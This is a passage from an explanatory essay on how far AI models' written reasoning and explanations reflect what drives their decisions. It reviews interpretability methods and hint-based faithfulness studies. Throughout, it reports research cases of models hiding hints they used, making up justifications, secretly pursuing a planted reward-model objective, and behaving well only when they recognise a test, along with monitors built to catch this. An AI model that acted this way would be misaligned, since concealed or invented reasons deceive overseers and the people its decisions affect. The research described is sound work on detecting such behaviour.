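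In November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), which used two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model performs without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning looks like. Some design changes improved performance without written reasoning, as did lower perplexity (more accurate prediction of text). Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning.

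Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If so, avoiding bad rewards will not be enough to keep them monitorable, because the scratchpad becomes less necessary as models get better at predicting text.

Later that month, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, with perplexity as one of the shared measures. Using perplexity fits the study's findings, although it is only an indirect measure of whether a reader would notice misconduct.

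Most of these statements come from one company describing its own models, but the UK government's AI Security Institute has reached a similar view from its own work. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A lender that finds one model's reasoning informative would therefore need to check again whenever it adopts a new model.

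## The view that the cause must be found inside the model

If a postcode changes a model's decision, it must affect the network's calculations, even if the written reasoning leaves it out. Interpretability researchers look for that effect in the activations, the numbers a network produces while it processes a particular input. Activations change from one loan application to the next, while the weights stay the same. For each token, a language model keeps a list of thousands of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to.

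It is fairly easy to show that these numbers contain the postcode, harder to show that the model used it, and harder still to trace how it led to a refusal.

### Probes

A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to read one fact from a model's activations. Suppose a lender wants to know whether its language model registers which side of the river an applicant lives on. It runs 2,000 applications through the model and records the activations h at one layer. It then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

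w · h + b

is above zero for applicants from the east and below zero for applicants from the west. If the formula gives the correct side for 97% of new applications, the activations contain that information.

The model's internal values could show whether an applicant lives in the east or the west even if the postcode had no effect on the decision, because the model has to read the whole form. The probe, a simple formula used to read this information from those values, may also have learned something else. If most applicants from the west have low incomes, a formula that detects low income will usually give the correct side. The lender can check for this by testing the probe on high earners from the west and low earners from the east. If a probe fails to find the information, it may still be there, stored in a way that a simple formula cannot read.

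### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. This is a counterfactual test inside the network. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate a common version, activation patching, with the unfinished sentence "Paris is the capital of". Researchers run the model on this sentence and on "Rome is the capital of". They then repeat the Paris run, but replace the activation at one word and one layer with the activation from the same place in the Rome run. In symbols, they compare

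M(x) with M(x; h(x) ← h(x′))

where M is the model, x is the Paris sentence, x′ is the Rome sentence and h is the activation they replace. If the model now continues with "Italy" instead of "France", its answer depended on what they copied. Repeating this at other words and layers shows where in the network the information matters.

A lender could learn that the postcode mattered just by changing it on the form. Patching is more useful for factors that are not on the form. For example, a model might infer an applicant's race from her name and address, and patching could test whether that inference affected the decision.

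Patching can also mislead. The copied activation may carry other information along with the postcode. If the network has two routes to the same answer, blocking one may change nothing, just as removing one of two penalties can leave an applicant below the cut-off. A large change may also put the network into a state it would never normally reach. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's internal signal for "opposite" with its signal for "synonym", they had to make the new signal six times its natural strength. The experiment was good evidence of what the signals represented, but a network may not respond to such a strong signal in the way it ordinarily works.

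### Features and attribution graphs

With probes and patching, researchers have to guess in advance what to look for. They could avoid guessing if they had a way to split a model's activity into parts with recognisable meanings. Single neurons are poor candidates because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, in which 30 million components called features replace the neurons. Only a few features are active at a time. The researchers label each one by reading passages that activate it, so a feature that responds to passages about Texas gets the label "Texas".

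They then draw an attribution graph, which links the active features by how much each contributes to the others and to the output, and remove the weak links. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method.

In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph showed that the model worked out the answer in two steps, rather than only recalling it. The Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well.

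This graph describes the stand-in, so Rudin's objection that two models can give the same answer for different reasons applies. Lindsey and colleagues respond by testing the graph's predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the model's Dallas features, its Texas features weakened and it named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". They had labelled the features before measuring these effects. Changing the original model's features is a stronger check than comparing the two models' answers. However, the researchers caution that their procedure guarantees some of the internal effects, and they put most weight on changes in the model's output.

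The method also revealed planning that the model had not written down. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active before it began the second line. When the researchers inserted features for a different final word into 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model does not always plan or the features sometimes fail to capture its planning.

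### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how the same model added 36 and 59. It used two paths at once:

| | What the features responded to | What they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The two paths combined to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The last-digit path used what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums.

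When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They found no sign of these steps in the graph.

The last-digit features were also active in text that did not look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The volume number ended in 6 and the year before the journal's first volume ended in 9, so the year of publication had to end in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what its label suggests.

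Carrying the one is a correct way to add, so the model's explanation is plausible, but it does not match the computation the researchers found. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made a similar mistake when they gave the usual reasons for preferring a pair of stockings. Because the graph is incomplete, the researchers cannot rule out that the model also carried the one somewhere the features did not capture. The model also gave its answer before explaining it, so the example provides little evidence about reasoning that a model writes while it works.

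The researchers examined that kind of reasoning by asking the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it could not do on its own, and suggesting in the prompt that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it had got this figure by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to reach the new one. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, the graph showed a real calculation and the suggestion did not change the result. But the researchers had a good idea beforehand of what they would find, and they could not explain why the model relied on the suggestion.

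### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's internal activity that it could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates an activation into a ranked list of words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the activation would affect the model's final layer, at that word and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 passages:

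J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in this layer)

J is a large table of numbers. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing a word gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The averaging separates what an activation tends to make the model say from its effect in one passage.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply. In another test, the model read web search results containing planted instructions, and the lens showed that it had registered them as suspicious.

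These words affect the model's work. When the researchers suppressed the activity that the lens detects, the model could still write fluently and make sense of its input, but it struggled with complex reasoning. People can therefore partly read some of a model's unwritten reasoning. The lens also picked up "fake" and "fictional" during some safety tests, and removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. Good behaviour in such a test may therefore depend on the model recognising that it is being tested.

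The lens works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. It also doesn't detect most of the model's features. The lens might therefore show nothing if a postcode lowered an applicant's score through automatic processing that never becomes available for the model to put into words.

Gurnee and colleagues compare their finding to a theory of human consciousness in which information becomes available for speech and reasoning once many parts of the brain share it. They take no position on whether models have experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache commented on the work while it was in progress, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and some of the later findings came in response to their questions.

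### Turning activations into sentences

Other researchers train language models to describe activations in sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. They put the activations into the oracle's input in place of ordinary words and add a question, such as whether a film review is positive. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers.

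Karvonen and colleagues measured the oracle's accuracy on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Each of 20 models hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For models that followed coded instructions without revealing them, the figures were 59% and 52%.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can answer correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation. Its answer would then describe the text the model had read rather than how the model had processed it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

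Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that does not require anyone to ask the right question. One copy of a model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction, which the researchers score as

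1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score does not prove that a description is true, because the two copies could be using a private code. To check for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

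The descriptions still contained many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were correct more often than those that did not. But the researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, which anyone can check, and claims about what the model was "thinking" need another kind of test.

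In one such test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula in the prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. This is direct evidence that the descriptions had captured something that affected the decision. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the publicly available version of the model.

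In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. A user who saw only the correct answer would have assumed it came from the tool.

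Li and colleagues checked accuracy more directly by training models to predict the results of experiments on a network. After seeing a question with a hint in it, for example, a model had to say whether removing the hint would change the network's answer. Researchers can run that experiment and compare. Li and colleagues also trained models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and scored the descriptions against existing labels:

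| Model that wrote the descriptions | Agreement with existing labels, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 63.9 or 74.1, depending on the set-up |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 |
| No trained model, only the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 |

They conclude that a model has some advantage in explaining its own computation, although a closely related model did just as well on this measure. The explanations come from a retrained copy of the model, and the original is unchanged. A lender using this method would therefore rely on the copy's account of the model that made the decision.

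### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Researchers can test whether any of this would expose real misconduct by planting a problem in a model and asking others to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe in detail. During training, a program called a reward model often scores a language model's output. Marks and colleagues trained Claude on documents about an invented Oxford study, according to which all reward models share 52 odd preferences. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained Claude to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

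The model also began to act on preferences from the remaining five, such as one for ending a requested poem with an extra verse about the poem itself. This suggested that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

Lindsey and colleagues later looked for this aim in the model's features and found a feature that represented the preferences described in the invented study. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversational format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the chance of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The Jacobian lens gave a similar result for a model trained this way, with "reward" and "bias" among its words.

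However, Lindsey and colleagues knew what had been planted, and they had built their features partly from the documents about the invented study. An auditor of an ordinary model would have neither advantage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at this audit depended crucially on access to the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the audit with AI agents that did not know about the experiment. Every agent could talk to the model. Some could also read descriptions of its activations, use a sparse autoencoder (another tool that splits activations into features) or search the training data. This time, the researchers built the interpretability tools without using the documents about the invented study. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model was exploiting known flaws in reward models:

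| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding descriptions | Effect of adding the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some agents found the hidden objective | No reliable improvement |
| All of it | More agents succeeded | No reliable improvement |
| Only the early training text, including the invented study | No benefit, because searching worked well on its own | No reliable improvement |

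The first row is the most important for outside auditors, who may not get the training data. But the descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. They mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already noticed, such as putting chocolate in a soup, with the aim behind it. The method also requires the model's activations, which auditors don't have if they can only send the model questions.

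Results from a wider set of models give less support for looking inside them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours that they do not disclose when asked. Interpretability tools sometimes helped the auditing agent, but it performed best with tools that only examined what the models wrote. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of conversations with each test model uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. An auditor with limited time would therefore have good reason to start by questioning the model.

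### From a mechanism to a reason

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Each graph contains "error nodes", which stand for whatever the features failed to reproduce and have no interpretation. The graphs do not show how attention moves information from one word to another. They show which features were active but not why others stayed inactive, so the researchers could not use them to explain why the model had failed to refuse a disguised request for bomb-making instructions. The researchers warn that if their method revealed no problems in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

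The labels on features can be wrong too. Li and colleagues measured how well different labels predicted when a feature would be active. Predictions based on the existing labels had an average correlation of 0.433 with the feature's activity, compared with 0.451 for those based on descriptions written by the retrained Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers had scored those descriptions against the existing labels, so some of the disagreements may have come from errors in the labels. In a lender's model, someone might label a feature "stable address" when it responds to expensive neighbourhoods.

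The computation required limits how much of a model's work anyone can examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method generates about 500 tokens to describe a single activation. They consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Even a complete and correctly labelled graph might not help the woman who was refused a loan, because it could contain hundreds of features. A counterfactual test would give her a simpler answer. The graph also would not justify using her postcode in the decision.

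These methods are more useful to the people responsible for the model, because they can suggest what to test when nobody knows where to look. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations kept referring to Russian long before it wrote any, as if it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data, searched it, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

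## Do a model's stated reasons match what drove its decision?

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, when it had used another method. But researchers can't tell from one example how often models misreport what drove an answer. To measure that, they need many decisions whose cause they already know, and the easiest way to get these is to introduce the cause themselves.

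### The hint test

In a counterfactual test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with one addition, such as a note that an expert prefers a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the note probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions the note.

Suppose a model answers 150 multiple-choice questions correctly, and researchers ask them again with hints towards wrong answers. With invented figures, the results might be:

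| After the hint, the model | Questions | Explanations that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the correct answer | 90 | Not counted |
| Switches to the hinted answer | 50 | 15 |
| Switches to another wrong answer | 10 | Not counted |

The mention rate, which most papers call faithfulness, is 15 out of 50, or 30%. It covers only the questions on which the hint changed the answer, so it doesn't measure how often hints change answers (50 of 150 questions here, or 33%). Users would also want to know how often a hint changes the answer without appearing in the explanation, which happened on 35 of the 150 questions, or 23%. A model with the same mention rate that followed only one hint in 1,000 would rarely mislead anyone in this way.

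Some of the 50 switches may have nothing to do with the hint, because a model can change its answer when asked again. If each question has four options, there are two wrong answers besides the hinted one. Ten switches went to those two, or five each, so about five of the switches to the hinted answer were probably unrelated to the hint too. If none of the explanations for those five mentions the hint, the corrected rate is 15 out of 45, or 33%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

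Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to the prompt, such as a pattern in the positions of the answers to earlier examples, or a claim that an authority favoured one answer. The models' answers to a set of hard reasoning tasks shifted towards the answers these cues favoured, but their explanations did not mention the cues. Position also influenced the shoppers who chose stockings, and they did not acknowledge it either.

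### What Anthropic found in 2025

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, became common from late 2024. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the hint test on two of them, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used six types of hint:

| Type of hint | What the researchers added |
|---|---|
| Expert opinion | A note that a Stanford professor favours an answer |
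| Earlier answer | A claim that the model chose this answer before |
| Visual pattern | A visual cue that picks out an answer |
| Metadata | Data tags about the question that include an answer |
| Grader | Material showing which answer the grading system accepts |
| Unauthorised access | A statement that the model has gained access to the system, with the answer |

When Claude used a hint, it mentioned it 25% of the time, averaged over the six types, and R1 did so 39% of the time. For the group of prompts that included unauthorised access, where a developer would most want to know, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Explanations that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to be brief. Mention rates also tended to be lower on harder questions.

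Chen and colleagues thought that training might raise these rates, because a model that had to rely more on its written reasoning to solve hard problems might write down more of what influenced it. They trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct answers. The mention rate at first rose by 63% of its starting value on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off, and further training did not take it above 28% on MMLU or 20% on GPQA.

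In the last experiment, researchers trained models to cheat by rewarding them for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in more than half of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often they made up a justification instead. In one example, a medical question asks which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and a hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint. The models left out the hint even though the reward depended on the answer and nothing in the described set-up penalised them for mentioning it.

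These results are good evidence that a chain of thought may not include everything that influenced a model's answer, but weaker evidence about hidden plans. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were contrived and that the questions were not hard enough to force the models to reason in writing. A reader commenting on the forum post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* similarly objected that the hints were easy enough for a model to use without writing anything.

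### Results from 2026

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. He asked each one 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint. The average rate at which a model followed the hints ranged from 20.2% to 44.6%. In the 10,276 cases where one of the five written hints changed the answer, the models mentioned the hint 69.7% of the time. Individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently mention hints more often.

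DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek's model may have changed, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. He scored the same explanations in two ways, and the results show how much the scoring matters:

| Type of hint | Mention rate according to one language-model judge | Mention rate according to a word search, with a panel for unclear cases |
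|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Expert opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The word search accepted any explanation containing a phrase such as "the professor believes", while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model writes that a professor prefers B, says it will work out the answer itself, and then argues for B, the word search counts the explanation as faithful but the judge may not. For hints based on expert opinion, this difference in scoring changed the share of explanations rated faithful by 43 percentage points, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst models.

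Readers who see only a model's final answer may also miss influences that appear in its reasoning. Young searched for hint-related words in both the models' reasoning and their final answers to the user. The words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that this gap varied with the hint. When a model followed what it took to be its own earlier answer, hint-related words appeared in the reasoning but not the answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 38.7% when it followed the professor's opinion. A lender's staff who read the model's reasoning could therefore see an influence that the applicant, who gets only the final explanation, would not.

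*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also asks models afterwards whether they had seen the hint. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to please the user, models confirmed seeing them 89.1% of the time but acknowledged them in their reasoning 43.6% of the time. Models that left out a hint had therefore usually noticed it. However, a model can notice a hint without using it. The models confirmed seeing 90.9% of the metadata hints but followed only 15.5%.

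Most of these tests use exam questions, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* covers decisions more like those on a loan or job application. In its hiring task, a model reads a job description and a résumé and decides whether to offer the candidate an interview. The procedure varies one attribute at a time and counts only the candidates whose decision changes. Suppose the decision changes for 60 of 1,000 candidates, with 45 changes favouring women and 15 favouring men. If sex made no difference, the changes should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Because the procedure tests many attributes, it requires stronger evidence for each one. It then discards any attribute that the model mentions in its reasoning.

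The procedure found influences that models did not mention in both hiring and lending. These are more relevant to employers and lenders than a planted note from a professor, because they come from the kind of information their models would read. The procedure reports only influences that passed a statistical test over many cases, so it can show that a model's explanations omit something in general, but not which candidate's explanation is wrong.

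### Clues that take work to use

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested the objection that Anthropic's hints were too easy. According to the scratchpad argument, a model that cannot use a hint internally should have to write something down, so METR made the hints harder.

The researchers collected difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept those that a model got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model solved one when given a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an invented software record that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase (54) plus 4,002, or 4,056. Another was an email exchange containing a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta, with a comment that the target answer was four more than the puzzle's solution.

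To measure a clue's difficulty, METR asked the model to state the answer the clue pointed to without writing any reasoning, and repeated this over 100 variations. METR classified the clue as trivial if the model was right at least 99% of the time, and as requiring written reasoning if it was right at most 1% of the time. The three types of clue that METR copied from Anthropic (the professor's opinion, the metadata and the grading code) were trivial for every model tested.

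Models often ignored the clues and tried to solve the original problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so more than 85% of the time for many clues. METR therefore wrote a special prompt, which it describes as rather unnatural, to make the models use the clues.

It then applied two standards. The strict standard, like Anthropic's, required the model to acknowledge using a clue. The relaxed standard also accepted reasoning that showed every major step in working the clue out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and a model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning fails the strict standard because it gives a false source for the sum, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the steps.

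Models were unreliable under the strict standard, even with complex clues. Under the relaxed standard, METR found only three possible failures in 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning. In those three, the model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue, but METR thought even these might be labelling errors.

METR also tested whether a monitor could detect that a model had used a clue. The monitor, OpenAI's o3, received the mathematics problem and the other model's reasoning and answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. Even for trivial clues, which models often failed to mention, it caught 99% on average.

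Such a detector's usefulness depends on how common the misconduct is. If 100 of 10,000 answers used a clue, it would catch about 99 of them. It would also flag 3.8% of the other 9,900, or about 376 honest answers, so only about one flag in five would be correct. That may be acceptable if someone can investigate all 475 flagged answers, but not if each flag automatically stops the model's work.

The mathematics problems probably also made detection easier. An honest solution to a hard problem needs a long derivation, so a correct answer without one looks suspicious. A loan refusal has no comparable warning sign, because the affordability sums can be sound even if the applicant's postcode decided the outcome. METR's result is therefore strong evidence that people can detect reasoning that a model has to do in writing, but little evidence that they can detect what drove a loan refusal.

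The findings held up when METR prompted the models to obscure their reasoning. METR also worked with the company Gray Swan, whose experts spent 119 hours looking for prompts that would make the models' reasoning less faithful or fool the detector. Both tests relied on prompting, though, which puts a different kind of pressure on models than training does.

### Whether explanations help predict decisions

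Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object to hint tests for another reason. The tests depend on models making a particular kind of mistake, which the researchers expect better models to stop making. They quote Anthropic's statement, published with Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning was faithful. The open models in Young's study still followed hints often enough for the test to work, but a developer whose model ignores hints would need another method.

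They instead ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant and gives her debts as the reason. An observer who believes this will expect the model to approve an otherwise identical applicant with no debts. If the model would reject that person too, because of the postcode, the explanation has made the observer's prediction worse.

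The test has four steps. A model makes a decision about one case and explains it. A second model, the predictor, sees that case, the decision and a similar case, and predicts the decision on the similar case. It then makes the prediction again with the explanation. Finally, the first model decides the similar case, which shows whether the predictions were right. The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

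If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the score is 30%. A score of 100% means the explanations allow perfect prediction, and a negative score means they mislead the predictor.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and averaged the results over five predictors. They drew 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, which needed separate treatment, the two cases in a pair came from real records and differed in at most two features. This avoids the impossible cases that can arise when a tester changes features independently.

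Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave scores of 11% to 37%. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

To test whether any sensible justification for the same decision would help the predictors just as much, Mayne and colleagues gave them explanations from other models that had made that decision. A model's own explanations were consistently more useful, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that an outsider lacks, and it is the best evidence here that their explanations are more than plausible stories.

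Even the best explanations left about two thirds of the predictors' errors uncorrected. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the similar case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

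That explanation hid the influence of sex, but most of the failures were not like this. On the income task, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading when the two cases differed in education as when they did not. Differences in sex, race or age barely changed the risk. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant information. An individual applicant cannot learn from an average over thousands of cases whether her own explanation is misleading.

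### Removing or supplying the cited reason

In hint tests, researchers start with a known influence and look for it in the explanation. They can also start with the explanation and test whether the factors it cites affected the decision. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) did this with 150 questions like those in US medical licensing exams. Six language models answered each question and listed clinical concepts as the reasons for their answers. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again.

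One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, whose mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol problems. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and chose the matching option. It cited five concepts. Removing the heart defect or either of two other concepts from the question changed its answer, but removing the jaw and palate abnormalities or the mother's substance use did not, so the model scored three out of five.

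Across all six models, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. Bolla and colleagues conclude that clinicians should treat such explanations as hypotheses about a model's reasoning. But their own results suggest another reason for caution. They also had GPT-4o-mini reword the questions without changing the medical content, and compared the answers:

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
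|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a supposed reason did. Some concepts may therefore have passed the test only because the model's answers were unstable. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of edit differ in size.

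A concept that mattered can also fail the test. A textbook case often contains several findings that point to the same diagnosis, and removing one may leave enough evidence for the same answer. This could explain why cited concepts passed less often when the model's answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues instead suspect that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Removing the cited concepts in pairs would help distinguish the two explanations.

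Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried the opposite edit. The "candidates" are possible answers to quiz questions, such as films and people, not job applicants. A model reads a short profile of each candidate, picks one, and names something missing from the profile of one it rejected. Rastogi then adds the missing information and asks again.

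In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later. It chose one film and wrote that it had rejected another because that film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence to the profile saying that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice, nor did adding either sentence to the profile of a third film that the model had not mentioned.

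The results were mixed. In the main comparison, three small open models answered 387 questions. When only one of the two sentences changed the choice, it was the relevant one 3.57 times as often as the irrelevant one. This finding did not replicate with three other models, or when the first three chose among six candidates instead of four. The location of the edit had the strongest effect. Even an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than to another candidate's. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, a tester might have credited the model's stated reason with an effect that came from drawing attention to a profile.

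A simpler check, reading the profile for the supposedly missing information, was more revealing. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific gap, the information was already there, so the stated reason was false. An employer could apply both checks to a hiring model that claims an applicant has no management experience. The employer could look for that experience in the application and, if it is absent, add it and see whether the decision changes.

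### Training models to report their influences

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried to improve explanations by rewarding accurate disclosure directly. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and recorded whether the model's decision changed and whether its explanation mentioned the insertion. They rewarded the model if both happened or neither did.

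In one of the researchers' examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. When they add the word "secretly" to the sentence, the model says instead that Jordan wants to take credit. A faithful explanation should then mention the secrecy. If adding the word had not changed the answer, the model would earn the reward for leaving the secrecy out of its explanation.

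This measure differs from the hint test because it also counts influences that a model mentions but did not use. With invented figures for 100 insertions:

| | Explanation mentions it | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the decision | 30 | 10 |
| Insertion did not change the decision | 10 | 50 |

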